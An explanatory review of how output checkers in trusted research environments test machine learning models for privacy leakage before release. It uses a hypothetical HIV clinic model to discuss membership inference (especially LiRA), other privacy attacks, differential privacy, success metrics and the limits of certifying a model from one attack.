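# Testing a Hardened Model with One Attack: What Resistance to Membership Inference Shows About Other Attacks

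## How a model is tested by attacking it

A machine learning model can reveal facts about the records it was trained on. Before releasing a model, organisations that hold confidential records therefore simulate attacks on it to measure what an outsider could learn or do. The most common test is membership inference, which tries to determine whether a given record was in the training data. If the attack does little better than chance, the model passes. This result covers only one attack, but the people who rely on it usually want to know about other attacks too.

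In a hypothetical case, a hospital has placed the records of 10,000 patients from its HIV clinic in a trusted research environment, a secure setting where approved researchers analyse confidential data and staff check every output before it leaves. Each record holds a patient's age, sex, postcode, other diagnoses, drugs and blood results, and whether the patient needed an emergency admission in the following year. A researcher trains a classifier (a model that sorts cases into categories) to predict those admissions. Other hospitals want to use the model, so she asks to take it out of the environment, and an output checker must decide whether to release it.

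A checker can inspect most outputs by looking at them. *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* (Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a table in which a single female accountant from Cornwall has died of a new Covid variant, and a competent checker will spot her. Nobody can inspect a model that way, because it may have millions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), usually stored in a binary file that no person can read. The file can also contain variable names, the state of the training process when it stopped and, for some kinds of model, training records, as *Disclosure control of machine learning models from trusted research environments (TRE)* (Mansouri-Benssassi, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) explains. That team interviewed 14 British and 6 international environments and found no mature process for checking models in any of them.

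Procedures for testing models this way have since appeared. Under the Eastern England Secure Data Environment's *Eastern England SDE Researcher Model Disclosure Control SOP* (2026), researchers look for risky settings while they develop a model and document its purpose and training. Software then simulates privacy attacks on the finished model, and output checkers use the results to decide whether to release it, send it back for revision or refuse it. HIC's *Disclosure control of AI/ML models* describes a similar routine at a Scottish environment, where a technical expert attacks the model and writes a "Model Attack Report", and staff base their decision on the worst case. *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends measures for the whole life of a project, including testing by attack.

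The checker can also keep the model inside the secure environment and let outsiders send it queries under supervision. Foresight, a model that predicts events such as heart attacks, was controlled even more tightly at first. NIHR Maudsley BRC (2025) reported that Foresight's pilot ran entirely within NHS England's secure environment, which gives access to de-identified data on 57 million people.

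### Hardening

The researcher may have hardened her classifier before submitting it. Hardening means changing a model's training, settings or outputs so that attacks succeed less often. Much hardening reduces overfitting, where a model performs markedly better on its training records than on new ones. An attacker can use that difference to work out which records the model was trained on.

A simpler model has fewer parameters, so it can store less detail about individual patients. Regularisation discourages a model from fitting individual records too closely, for instance by penalising large parameter values during training. DP-SGD limits ("clips") each record's gradient, which is the adjustment the record would make to the model at each training step, and adds random noise. Altering outputs changes what users receive without changing what the model has learned, for example by rounding scores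 or returning only the most likely category.

A researcher can often harden a model without losing performance by avoiding risky settings. Preen and Smith (2025), in *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, compared many settings for models built from decision trees. The settings kept roughly the same order of risk from one dataset to the next, and more accurate models were not systematically riskier. The noise in DP-SGD usually does reduce accuracy, but it gives the hospital a mathematical limit, called differential privacy, on how much one record can change the distribution of trained models.

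Write $M$ for the training procedure, $S$ and $S'$ for two datasets that differ in one record, and $E$ for any set of models that training might produce. The procedure satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every such set,

$$\Pr[M(S) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(S') \in E] + \delta.$$

*Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (2025) gives the definition in this form. The probabilities come from the randomness in training. Suppose that epsilon is 1 and delta is negligible. If an outcome has a 1% chance when a patient's record is absent, it has at most about a 2.7% chance when the record is present, because $e^1$ is about 2.7. At an epsilon of 10, the multiplier is about 22,000, so the formula allows that same outcome to have any probability when the record is present. A patient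 with five records in the data gets the stated guarantee only if $S$ and $S'$ may differ in all five.

### Five attacks on the hospital's model

Suppose Daniel is a patient at the HIV clinic, and his curious employer has obtained his medical details from an insurance claim that does not mention HIV. In membership inference, the employer uses the model to decide whether Daniel's record was in the training data. Every training record came from the clinic, so a confident yes would effectively reveal that Daniel has HIV. The harm depends on the dataset, since a yes would reveal little if the hospital had trained the model on everyone in the country.

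In attribute inference, an attacker who knows part of a record uses the model to guess an unknown value. Here the employer knows that Daniel attends the clinic and wants to find out whether he has hepatitis C. The employer can enter Daniel's details once with hepatitis C and once without, and keep the version whose prediction better fits what later happened to him. A good guess does not necessarily mean that Daniel's record leaked. If the model has correctly learned that patients on a certain drug tend to have hepatitis C, the employer can make the same guess about anyone who takes the drug. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, therefore compared an attacker's success on people inside and outside the training data, and counted only the difference.

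Reconstruction needs no particular patient at the outset. The attacker tries to recover whole training records, exactly or nearly, and sometimes this takes no skill at all: support vector machines and nearest-neighbour classifiers, two common types of model, keep training records in the saved file in order to work. How near is near enough is less clear. Ritchie and colleagues observe that clinicians who treated an unusual tumour might recognise it from an imperfect copy of the scan. (For text that a language model produces word for word, the usual term is extraction.)

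Property inference reveals a statistic about the training data as a whole. An outsider might learn what share of the clinic's patients are women, or inject drugs, without learning anything about Daniel. The hospital may well consider such figures confidential. An auditor might also run the same attack to check whether a dataset under-represents some group. *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022) mentions this use.

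In model extraction, the attacker copies the model's behaviour by querying it. A company might send thousands of invented patient records to the hospital's query service, record the predictions and train its own model on them. Whoever paid for the original model bears the direct loss. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Attacks*, cite an early demonstration of this attack against commercial prediction services run by Amazon and BigML.

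Papers use these names inconsistently, so a checker who compares reports has to look at what each attacker recovered. The meaning of "model inversion" varies the most. Ritchie and colleagues use it to mean re-creating training data, and Wu and colleagues list papers in which it means attribute inference. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) uses it to mean recovering aggregate details about a class.

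### What the attacker can reach

An attacker with black-box access can send the model inputs and see only its outputs. A service may return a probability for each category or just the top category, and it may limit the number of queries. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, and so can inspect every parameter and run the model without limit. Salem and colleagues describe several grey-box cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the model's architecture and some of its training settings.

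Our researcher wants to take the file away. If she publishes it, anyone can get the weights, and a query cap no longer protects Daniel. If the hospital keeps the file on its own server, outsiders at first get only the model's outputs. Salem and colleagues point out that a successful model extraction attack can give an attacker who sees only outputs something close to white-box access. This is one reason for a hospital to care about extraction even if it has no commercial interest in the model.

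Attackers also differ in what they know beforehand. Many membership attacks require data that resemble the training data. The attacker uses them to train shadow models, which stand in for the target and whose training records the attacker knows. The hospital's own tester has the actual training data.

A researcher could deliberately hide patient records inside a model's parameters and carry them out. Ritchie and colleagues take this possibility seriously because a whole scan or genome may be worth stealing and checkers have no established way to find one. A test that simulates an outside attack on an honest researcher's model is poorly suited to detecting this kind of theft.

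### Measuring success

To score a membership attack, the tester needs to know who was in the training data. She takes 1,000 patients who were (members) and 1,000 similar patients whose records the researcher held back from training (non-members), and runs the attack on all of them. The true positive rate is the share of members that the attack flags as members, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags as members.

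Advantage measures how much better an attacker does than someone without the model, on a scale from 0 to 1. Yeom and colleagues show that for membership, with equal numbers of members and non-members, it equals the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Suppose a test includes 1,000 of each. A broad attack that flags 520 members and 480 non-members has an advantage of 0.52 − 0.48, or 0.04. A narrow attack that flags 20 members and no non-members has an advantage of only 0.02, but it is plainly the more worrying attack. An employer who uses the broad attack gets a list of 1,000 names, nearly half of them wrong, while the narrow attack exposes 20 people and is right about all of them in this test.

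Chance can also explain the broad attack's result far more easily. Preen and Smith propose asking how often random flagging would do as well. Picking 1,000 of the 2,000 people at random would include 520 or more members about 4% of the time. Picking 20 at random would yield only members less than once in a million tries.

This is why Carlini and colleagues argue for a different measure, the true positive rate at a low false positive rate. The tester makes the attack stricter until it mislabels only a small fixed share of non-members as members, say 0.1%, and then measures the share of members it still finds. In their 2021 experiment on an image classifier, a simple attack that labeled records with a small prediction error as members was right 60% of the time overall, an advantage of about 0.2, but it found no members at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

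Even the narrow attack may be less reliable than its zero errors among 1,000 non-members suggest, because that result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.3%. An outsider who tries the attack on a wider population will also meet many more non-members than members. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) assumes for its own assessment that one person in ten is a member. With that proportion and a 0.3% error rate, only about 43% of the narrow attack's flags would be correct. The 20 patients in the test are no less exposed, but a tester who wants to claim near-certainty for real-world attacks needs many more than 1,000 non-members.

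Differential privacy limits these rates directly. Let $E$ be the set of models for which the attack would flag Daniel. The definition then gives, for his record,

$$\text{true positive rate} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false positive rate} + \delta.$$

If epsilon is 1 and an attack's false positive rate is 0.1%, the attack could correctly flag a given member in at most about 0.27% of training runs, plus delta. If delta is tiny, no attack with a true false positive rate of zero could find 2% of members.

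For attacks other than membership inference, the baseline must be chosen more carefully. Salem and colleagues define advantage as $(p - G)/(1 - G)$, where $p$ is the attacker's success rate and $G$ is the success rate of someone who knows the same background facts but has no access to the model. If 90% of the clinic's patients do not have hepatitis C, a person who always guesses "no" is right 90% of the time, so $G$ is 0.9. An attacker who is right 92% of the time using the model then has an advantage of only 0.2.

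There is no agreed pass mark for any of these numbers. Preen and Smith report a range of metrics because specialists have not settled on one. Ritchie and colleagues describe a deeper disagreement between computer scientists, who count true and false positives, and the staff of research environments, who do not want anyone to believe they have identified a patient, whether or not the belief is correct.

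### From a failed attack to a safe model

Preen and Smith insist on the difference between ruling out a model's release and being able to say that the model is safe. The first is much easier. One successful attack shows that the model leaks, and the checker can refuse it without knowing anything about other attacks. (Some would say that she refuses too readily. Jebreel and colleagues reviewed prominent membership attacks on classifiers and concluded that, under realistic conditions, they pose only a weak threat, so that testers who rely on them overstate the risk and sacrifice accuracy for nothing. Their complaint is about models that fail the test.)

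When the attack fails, the checker has to argue that all other attacks would fail too. The argument for relying on a single membership test has four premises.

1. **The attack that the tester ran is about as strong as any other attack with the same aim.** If it is not, the model may have passed because the attacker was weak. Preen and Smith used LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack, partly because they regard it as representative of the best current methods.

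2. **The defence removed the leak, and not merely the sign that the attack reads.** A membership attack works from some outward sign, such as unusual confidence about patients whom the model has seen before. The sign could disappear because the model no longer depends much on any one patient, or because someone has altered the scores on their way out.

3. **An attacker who cannot infer membership cannot learn anything else that matters.** The thought behind this is that membership is the least an attacker could want, a single yes or no. Someone who had recovered Daniel's entire record from the model would presumably also know that it was in there. Carlini and colleagues call membership inference "more fundamental" than the other privacy attacks they list, and Yeom and colleagues suggested that attribute inference may be the harder of the two.

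4. **A future attacker will know and be able to do no more than the tester.** The tester does start with large advantages. She can have the weights, the training records and the researcher's code, and Preen and Smith deliberately give their simulated attacker better information than a real one would have, so as to estimate an upper bound on the risk. But the checker decides once, and the file may circulate for years among people she will never meet, who may have newer methods and data that she has not seen.

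If all four premises hold, the failed attack is good evidence that the model is safe to release. If the checker doubts one of them, her next step depends on which one it is. If she thinks the attack may have been too weak, she needs a stronger attack of the same kind. If she suspects that the defence has only hidden the sign this attack relies on, she needs an attack that uses a different sign. If she doubts that a model that resists membership inference will also resist other attacks, she has reason to run those attacks directly, including attribute inference and reconstruction. No further test before release can fully settle what later attackers will be able to do, so a checker who worries mainly about them may prefer to keep the model file private and only answer queries.

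## What one membership attack measures

In LiRA, the attack that Preen and Smith chose, the tester has Daniel's record and the finished model, and must decide whether the researcher trained the model with that record or without it. If she could list every model that each kind of training might produce, she could calculate the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often this model turns up when Daniel's record is in the data than when it is not. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, no test catches more members at the same false positive rate than one based on this ratio.

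Nobody can compute the ratio for a whole model with millions of parameters. Carlini and colleagues therefore replaced the model with one number that measures how well the model predicts the right answer for the record being tested. This makes the attack practical, but the lemma now covers only tests that use that number. If Daniel's record changed the model without affecting its prediction for Daniel, LiRA will miss the change.

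### LiRA step by step

1. The tester trains many shadow models on random samples of similar data, half of them with Daniel's record and half without it.
2. She enters Daniel's details into each shadow model and notes $p$, the probability it gives to what really happened to him.
3. She converts each probability into a score, $\phi(p) = \log(p/(1-p))$. Probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, while these scores roughly follow a bell curve, which a mean and a standard deviation describe.
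4. She fits one bell curve to the scores from models trained with Daniel and another to the scores from models trained without him.
5. She enters Daniel's details into the hospital's model, computes its score, and divides the height of the "with" curve at that score by the height of the "without" curve.

Suppose the scores have a mean of 4 among models trained with Daniel's record and a mean of 1 among models trained without it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. In terms of probabilities, a typical shadow model gives the right outcome a 98% chance if it has seen Daniel and a 73% chance if it has not. The hospital's model gives it 97%, which is a score of 3.5. The likelihood ratio is then

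$$\Lambda = \frac{e^{-(3.5-4)^2/2}}{e^{-(3.5-1)^2/2}} = e^{3} \approx 20.$$

A score of 3.5 is about 20 times as likely if Daniel was in the training data as if he was not. How probable this makes his membership depends on how probable the attacker thought it was before seeing the score. A ratio of 20 raises a probability of 50% to about 95%, but if only one candidate in ten is a member, it raises the probability for Daniel from 10% to about 69%.

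A strict tester might not flag Daniel. If she flagged him whenever his score reached 3.5, she would wrongly flag him in about 0.6% of the models trained without him. To bring that down to 0.1%, she would have to require a score of about 4.1, where the ratio is about 118, and she would then miss him in more than half of the models trained on him.

Another patient's case is so typical that the model predicts it well either way, with a mean score of 3.6 when her record is in the data and 3.4 when it is not. If her score is also 3.5, her likelihood ratio is 1, and the attacker learns nothing. Early membership attacks applied one cut-off to everybody, so they had to treat her and Daniel alike. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) describes calibration to each record as a great improvement.

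In the 2021 experiment on an image classifier, the simple attack used one cut-off for all images and found no members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Using a separate cut-off for each image raised the share of members found to 1.7%. Adding the rescaled scores and bell curves raised it to 5.6%, and querying 18 flipped or shifted copies of each image raised it to 8.4%. Overall accuracy rose only from 59.4% to 63.8%, so a tester who looked only at accuracy would have seen little difference between the attacks.

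LiRA takes a lot of computation because it requires training many shadow models. Carlini and colleagues found that its performance deteriorates quickly with fewer than 64 of them. They also proposed a less demanding "offline" version, which uses only models trained without the record and measures how surprising the observed score would be for a non-member. An attacker can therefore train the shadow models in advance instead of training new ones for each person. In 2021 the offline version did nearly as well, finding 7.1% of members instead of 8.4%.

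Later work found a wider gap. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, still treat LiRA as the strongest method for an attacker with many shadow models, but they found it much weaker against well-trained targets. On the same image dataset, the full attack found 10.3% of members of an overfitted model at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Standard measures against overfitting cut this to 2.7%, and starting from a network already trained on other images cut it to 0.5%. The models also became more accurate. Against the last of these models, the offline version found 0.1% of members, the same as random guessing. A tester who ran only the offline version would have seen no sign of leakage, although the full attack found about five times as many members as chance.

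A low average can also hide a few badly exposed people. Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 images with random labels to the training data and found them far easier to detect than ordinary images. A model is unlikely to give a wrong label much confidence unless it was trained on that image with that label. The clinic's equivalent would be a patient whose outcome nobody would have predicted from his record.

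### Preen and Smith's experiment

Preen and Smith used LiRA to study decision trees, random forests and XGBoost models, which researchers often build from tables of patient records. A decision tree uses a series of questions to sort records into groups called "leaves", and everyone in a leaf gets the same prediction. A random forest averages many trees, and XGBoost builds trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of the ones before it. Preen and Smith tested all three on six tabular datasets, including records of intensive care patients, liver patients and synthetic emergency department visits. Every task had two possible answers, as with the hospital's admission model.

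They tested about 73,600 combinations of dataset, model type and settings. For each combination, they split the data at random ten times, trained a model each time and attacked it with LiRA, using 100 shadow models. The attack had to distinguish the training records from a third part of the data, which was not used to train the model or measure its accuracy. They averaged the results over the ten runs.

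Preen and Smith wanted to know whether a researcher could spot risky settings before training anything. They needed a single measure of risk, so they compared seven measures of the attack's success, including advantage and the true positive rate at low false positive rates. The measures ranked the settings in much the same order, so they kept one, the AUC. This is the probability that the attack gives a randomly chosen member a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 means the attack does no better than chance.

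They then used Kendall's rank correlation to check whether settings that were risky on one dataset were also risky on another. This correlation is the share of pairs of settings that fall in the same order of risk on both datasets, minus the share that fall in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.72 means that 86% of pairs are in the same order on both datasets.

| Model type | Mean rank correlation between datasets (range) | Mean accuracy of the risk rules on new datasets |
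|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.64 (0.45 to 0.81) | 91.4% |
| Random forest | 0.72 (0.51 to 0.88) | 95.2% |
| XGBoost | 0.67 (0.48 to 0.84) | 94.1% |

The rules in the last column predict whether a combination of settings falls in the riskiest fifth. Preen and Smith derived them from one intensive care dataset and tested them on the other five. One rule flags decision trees that are allowed to make more than seven splits in a row, have leaves with seven or fewer patients, and split groups of 15 or fewer. Calling every combination low-risk would be 80% accurate, which makes the rules' accuracies a little less impressive. The rules still find most of the riskiest combinations, though on one dataset the XGBoost rules missed 22% of them.

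Following the rules reduces predictive performance only slightly. On the heart failure data, avoiding the flagged decision trees lowered the best achievable AUC for the medical prediction by 0.0011. On another dataset, avoiding the flagged random forests lowered the best achievable prediction AUC by 0.005 and the attack's AUC by 0.13. A researcher who insists on a flagged setting should therefore have to explain why she needs it, as Preen and Smith suggest.

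### Seven measures of the same attack

The agreement among the seven measures justifies using one of them to rank settings. It does not show that the ranking would hold for other attacks, because all seven come from the same LiRA scores for the same records. If LiRA gives an exposed patient a low score, the error affects all seven measures. The experiment included no attribute inference or reconstruction attacks, and no other membership attack to check LiRA against.

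The measures also agree more on which settings are riskier than on whether an attack worked. Preen and Smith counted a true positive rate as statistically significant if random guessing would match it less than 5% of the time. Of the 73,600 combinations, only 451 gave a significant result at a false positive rate of 1%, and 97 at 0.1%. Some of these may be false alarms, since such a test can wrongly flag up to one in twenty harmless models.

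Many of the datasets were too small for the other 73,000 or so to count as evidence of safety. The liver dataset has 583 patients, and 0.1% of 583 is less than one person, so at that rate the attack is allowed no false accusations. If it names four people from a pool with equal numbers of members and non-members, and all four are members, the result is not significant, because random picks would do as well about 6% of the time. With five out of five, the figure is about 3% and the result counts.

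Another of the seven measures gave a very different result. Preen and Smith sorted records by how confidently LiRA called them members, then subtracted the share of real members at the bottom of the list from the share at the top. Even when they compared only the top and bottom 0.1%, the difference was significant for more than half of the models. But an attack can also raise its score on this measure by recognising people who were not in the training data. In the 2021 image experiment, only 48% of the images that the simple attack most confidently called members were members, while all of those it most confidently called non-members were non-members. That attack would score 0.48 on this measure, where chance gives 0, although it could not reliably identify any member.

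### Why a model can fail but not be certified

Because LiRA takes so much computing, Preen and Smith also looked for warning signs that a tester can read from a trained model and its training data. They took three from the rules that statistical offices apply to tables and regressions:

- The model has too many adjustable values for the number of records. For regressions, research environments usually require at least ten more records than parameters.
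- Too few training records share the same output, as when a leaf contains only two patients.
- The model is almost certain that some record does not belong to a category, which reveals something about everyone in that record's group.

Models with these signs were nearly always vulnerable to LiRA, with only a handful of exceptions. But many models without any of the signs also gave LiRA some success. Preen and Smith conclude that the signs are sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability: a model that shows them is almost certainly vulnerable, and a model that does not may be vulnerable anyway. ("Vulnerable" here means that LiRA's measured success was above zero, and as the significance tests show, that is a low bar.)

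A model can pass such a check and still depend on one person. Suppose a tree must have at least ten patients in each leaf. Daniel's leaf has exactly ten, and three of them, including Daniel, needed an emergency admission, so the tree predicts a 30% risk for everyone in the leaf. Without Daniel, and with the rest of the tree unchanged, the leaf would have two admissions among nine patients, and the predicted risk would be 22%. The leaf satisfies the rule, but an attacker who knows enough about the other nine could still tell whether Daniel was in the training data.

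Preen and Smith suggest running their checks in sequence. The researcher first avoids risky settings, the tester then looks for warning signs in the trained model, and only models that pass both stages go on to LiRA. Any stage can rule a model out, but passing one only qualifies it for the next. LiRA comes last because it takes the most computation, and no later test can catch what it misses. If LiRA fails, the tester knows only that this attack, with these shadow models, could not infer much about membership from one score per patient, which is not enough to certify the model.

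### What the worst-case attack covers

The fourth premise of the argument for relying on a single test was that a future attacker will know no more than the tester and be able to do no more. The claim about knowledge is well supported, at least when both use the same attack. Carlini and colleagues found that LiRA weakens when the attacker's data come from a different source than the target's. Jebreel and Sánchez found that outsiders also struggle to choose a cut-off. Against a well-regularised image classifier, a tester who used the true list of members to set a very strict cut-off identified no non-members as members. If an outsider had to set the cut-off from shadow models, about 91% of the candidates they identified as members would be members if one candidate in ten were a member, and about 67% if one in a hundred were.

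Smith, Preen and colleagues (2022) give the tester an even greater advantage in *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments*. Their toolkit, SACRO-ML, includes a "worst-case" membership attack, which they added because nobody can control what new attacks people will use on a model after release. The tester collects the target model's predictions for patients inside and outside the training data, and labels each prediction "member" or "non-member". She trains a second model, normally a random forest, to tell the two groups apart, and tests it on predictions she held back. By default, she holds back 20% and repeats the process ten times, according to SACRO-ML's *Worst Case Attack*.

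No real attacker would start with this list, because it already shows who was in the data. The test provides it to remove the attacker's uncertainty and so find the most that an attacker could achieve. Smith and colleagues call the result an even stronger upper bound than one from a "leave-one-out" attack, in which an idealised attacker knows every training record except the one in question.

This is a bound on the value of knowing the members, for an attacker who uses the information in this particular way. The random forest receives only the target's predicted probabilities, sorted from highest to lowest. For the hospital's model, a 97% chance of admission and a 97% chance of no admission therefore look the same. The tester can add whether each prediction was correct, but this option is off by default. The attack does not use the model's weights, so it cannot detect a leak that shows only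 there. (For membership this may not cost much: Jebreel and Sánchez cite work in which attacks on the weights did only slightly better than attacks on the outputs.)

The attack also does not compare each patient with shadow models. Daniel and the typical patient from the earlier example both have a score of 3.5, so the random forest must treat them alike, while LiRA gives Daniel a ratio of 20 and the typical patient a ratio of 1. The difference between attacks can be large. Jebreel and Sánchez ran two attacks on the overfitted image classifier and set the cut-off for each using the true list of members. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack with one cut-off on the raw output found 0.097% of members, while LiRA found 10.27%. A random forest is more flexible than a single cut-off and might do better, but knowing who the members are does not guarantee that it will do as well as LiRA,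 let alone as well as an attack not yet invented.

SACRO-ML's documentation is inconsistent about the worst-case attack. It describes the attack as a good estimate of an attacker's maximum capability, but then warns that the attack's average accuracy could hide the exposure of two people with a rare disease, and recommends LiRA for a more comprehensive check. The worst-case attack would be more accurately described as a first test that takes little computation and gives the attacker unusually good information.

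Nor does the bound cover attackers with other aims, such as an employer who wants to find out whether Daniel has hepatitis C. (SACRO-ML has a separate worst-case test for attribute inference.)

The premise is weakest on what a future attacker will be able to do, as LiRA's own history shows. The best earlier attack that Carlini and colleagues tried on their image classifier found 2.2% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, while LiRA found 8.4% at the same rate. A tester in 2020 could have had every training record and still missed most of the members LiRA found, because she did not have LiRA. Future attackers may also have data that no tester can get today, such as a second model that another team later trains on some of the same patients and releases.

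### What 300 failures show

Some checkers may hope to make up for this with more testing. Medicine has a simple rule for how much an absence of bad events shows. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explain that if an event has not happened in $n$ cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about $3/n$, provided that $n$ is above 30. The rule follows from asking how large the true rate $p$ could be before $n$ failures in a row became surprising:

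$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Suppose the tester picks 300 of the clinic's 10,000 training patients at random, runs LiRA on each with a cut-off fixed in advance, and identifies none. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% on the share of training patients the attack can identify, so the same attack could still identify up to 100 people. To lower that limit to 10 people, she would need to test about 3,000 patients and identify none.

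The calculation also assumes that every trial uses the same attack. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see a report of no drug side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If 300 patients take a drug without having a heart attack, the rule limits the likely rate of heart attacks. It doesn't limit the likely rate of liver damage if nobody tested their livers. Likewise, 300 failed LiRA trials include no trials of attribute inference, reconstruction or a membership attack that uses a different sign. Running LiRA on all 10,000 patients would remove the sampling uncertainty, but the tester would still have no trials of those attacks.

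## Whether one membership attack can stand for the others

The first premise of the argument for relying on a single test is that the tester's attack is about as strong as any other with the same aim. "Strong" usually means that the attack finds many members at a given false positive rate. But two equally strong attacks may find different people, because an attacker who wants to know whether Daniel was in the training data can use signals other than the one LiRA uses. If LiRA finds 20 of the clinic's patients and another attack finds 20 others, a hospital that protects only the first 20 leaves the others exposed to the second attack.

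*Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2021) identified records that one attack detected and another missed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this disagreement across seven attacks in *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*. Several of these attacks use the model's loss on a record, which is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability.

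| Attack | What it reads | Shadow models per run |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | The loss on the record, compared with the average for training records | 0 |
| Class-NN | The full list of confidence scores, one for each category | 10 |
| Augmentation | The labels that the model gives to rotated copies of an image | 1 |
| Difficulty calibration | The loss on the record, minus a shadow model's loss on it | 1 |
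| LiRA | Confidence in the right answer, compared with shadow models trained with and without the record | 20 |
| Reference | The share of shadow models that are no more confident in the right answer than the target | 20 |
| Loss trajectory | The loss on the record at each stage as a copy learns to imitate the target | 1 |

The experiments used three image datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10), shopping records (Purchase100) and Texas hospital discharge records (Texas100). Each dataset supplied 15,000 records to train the target model, 15,000 to serve as non-members and 30,000 for the attacker's own models. Most of the results below come from CIFAR-10.

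### Repeating one attack

Most of these attacks depend partly on chance, because the attacker splits her data at random and trains shadow models from random starting points. Wang and colleagues ran each attack six times against the same target, changing only the random seed. They compared the runs in pairs using the Jaccard index, which is the number of members that both runs found divided by the number that at least one run found. If two runs find 100 members each and have 57 in common, the index is 57/143, or about 0.4.

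The index averaged less than 0.4 among the attacks that involve randomness. The loss attack involves none, so its runs are identical. Each run had a false positive rate of 10%, which is much looser than the 0.1% that testers usually care about. Jebreel and Sánchez mistakenly give the rate as 0.1% when they cite this result.

The random split of the attacker's data mattered more than the shadow models' initial weights. Giving all the models the same weights at the start changed the index by no more than 0.05. Some attacks also train a final classifier to recognise members, which added more variation. Even when every run used the same shadow models, consistency rose by only 8% to 12%. Using more shadow models helped slightly.

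Wang and colleagues define an attack's coverage as the members found by at least one run, and its stability as the members found by every run. If five of the six runs flag Daniel, he counts towards coverage but not stability.

Coverage can grow through luck alone. Six independent runs that each flagged 10% of people at random would together flag 47% of them, while the chance of all six flagging any given person would be one in a million. Stability is therefore better evidence that someone is exposed. It is still not proof, because the runs attack the same model and could all wrongly flag a non-member whose outcome the model happens to predict unusually well. In the experiment, for LiRA, difficulty calibration and loss trajectory, over 95% of the people flagged by every run were members. But at a strict cut-off, where each run had a false positive rate of 1%, most attacks found fewer than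 50 stable members out of 15,000.

### Comparing different attacks

At the 10% false positive rate, the Jaccard index between two attacks was generally below 0.4 for coverage and below 0.1 for stability. If two attacks each have 100 stable members, an index of 0.1 means they share about 18. LiRA and the reference attack agreed more than most pairs, probably because they use shadow models in similar ways. The loss attack overlapped little with any of the others.

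Some of these figures could be low even if the attacks expose the same people. Many of the flags that make up coverage may be lucky guesses, which different attacks rarely share. The stability index also falls when one set is much larger than the other. If one attack has 2,000 stable members and another has 200, their index cannot exceed 0.1, even if all 200 are among the 2,000. This particularly affects the loss attack, whose stable set does not shrink when the attack is repeated.

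Wang and colleagues think the attacks find different members largely because they use different signals. To test this, they ran Class-NN with the model's highest confidence score alone, with the top three scores and with all ten. The versions with three and ten scores found similar sets of members, because the scores below the third are usually close to zero. The version with one score found a more distinct set. The versions with more scores tended to find members whose highest score was well above their second highest. Wang and colleagues call this analysis preliminary, but it isolates the effect of the signal because the rest of the attack stayed the same.

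Some of the attacks agreed much more about extreme cases. When Wang and colleagues gave 300 training images the wrong labels, LiRA and difficulty calibration found nearly all of them, with a Jaccard index of 0.97 for coverage. Both attacks compare the target with shadow models, so mislabelled images stand out, as they did in the 2021 experiment. Class-NN and the augmentation attack did worse on these images than on ordinary ones, because neither had been trained on anything like them. For a patient whose outcome nobody would have predicted, LiRA may therefore be a good substitute for difficulty calibration, but Class-NN would be a poor substitute for LiRA.

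### The cost of counting any hit

If attacks find different members, the tester can combine them. Wang and colleagues tried three ways of doing so. All three flag a person if at least one attack does, but they differ in how they settle disagreements between runs of the same attack:

- The coverage rule accepts a flag from any run.
- The stability rule requires every run to agree.
- The majority rule requires more than half of the runs to agree.

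Accepting a flag from any attack also collects every attack's mistakes. Suppose the tester runs three attacks, each with a false positive rate of 1%. If they all wrongly flag the same non-members, the combined rate is still 1%. If they never wrongly flag the same person, it is 3%. If their mistakes are independent, it is

$$1-(1-0.01)^3 = 2.97\%.$$

Among the tester's 1,000 non-members, that means between 10 and 30 false accusations.

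Before comparing this combination with one attack at a 1% false positive rate, the tester has to make the individual attacks stricter until the combination's false positive rate is also 1%. Without this adjustment, three useless attacks that each flagged 1% of people at random would together find about 3% of members, three times as many as any one of them, but they would also flag about 3% of non-members. If the attacks' mistakes are independent, each of the three needs a false positive rate of about 0.33% for the combination to reach 1%.

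Recalibrating can remove the gain from combining attacks. Suppose each of three attacks finds 5% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, but only 3% at the stricter cut-off that keeps their combined rate at 1%. If the three find different members, the combination finds 9%. If they find the same members but make different mistakes, it finds 3%, less than the 5% that one attack finds alone.

In the experiment, at a false positive rate of 1% per run, the coverage of some attacks over many runs was about five times what a single run found. That comparison leaves out the extra false positives. The AUC, which reflects them, fell under the coverage rule for three of the four attacks that Wang and colleagues later combined.

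A tester should also choose the cut-offs on one group of people and measure the result on another. Otherwise, if she tries many combinations, one may look best only by chance.

### What combining attacks gained

Wang and colleagues combined four attacks (LiRA, the reference attack, difficulty calibration and loss trajectory), with six runs of each. They left out the other three because requiring agreement between runs did not make those attacks more precise. They varied the cut-offs and plotted each combination's true positive rate against its actual false positive rate, so these comparisons are properly calibrated.

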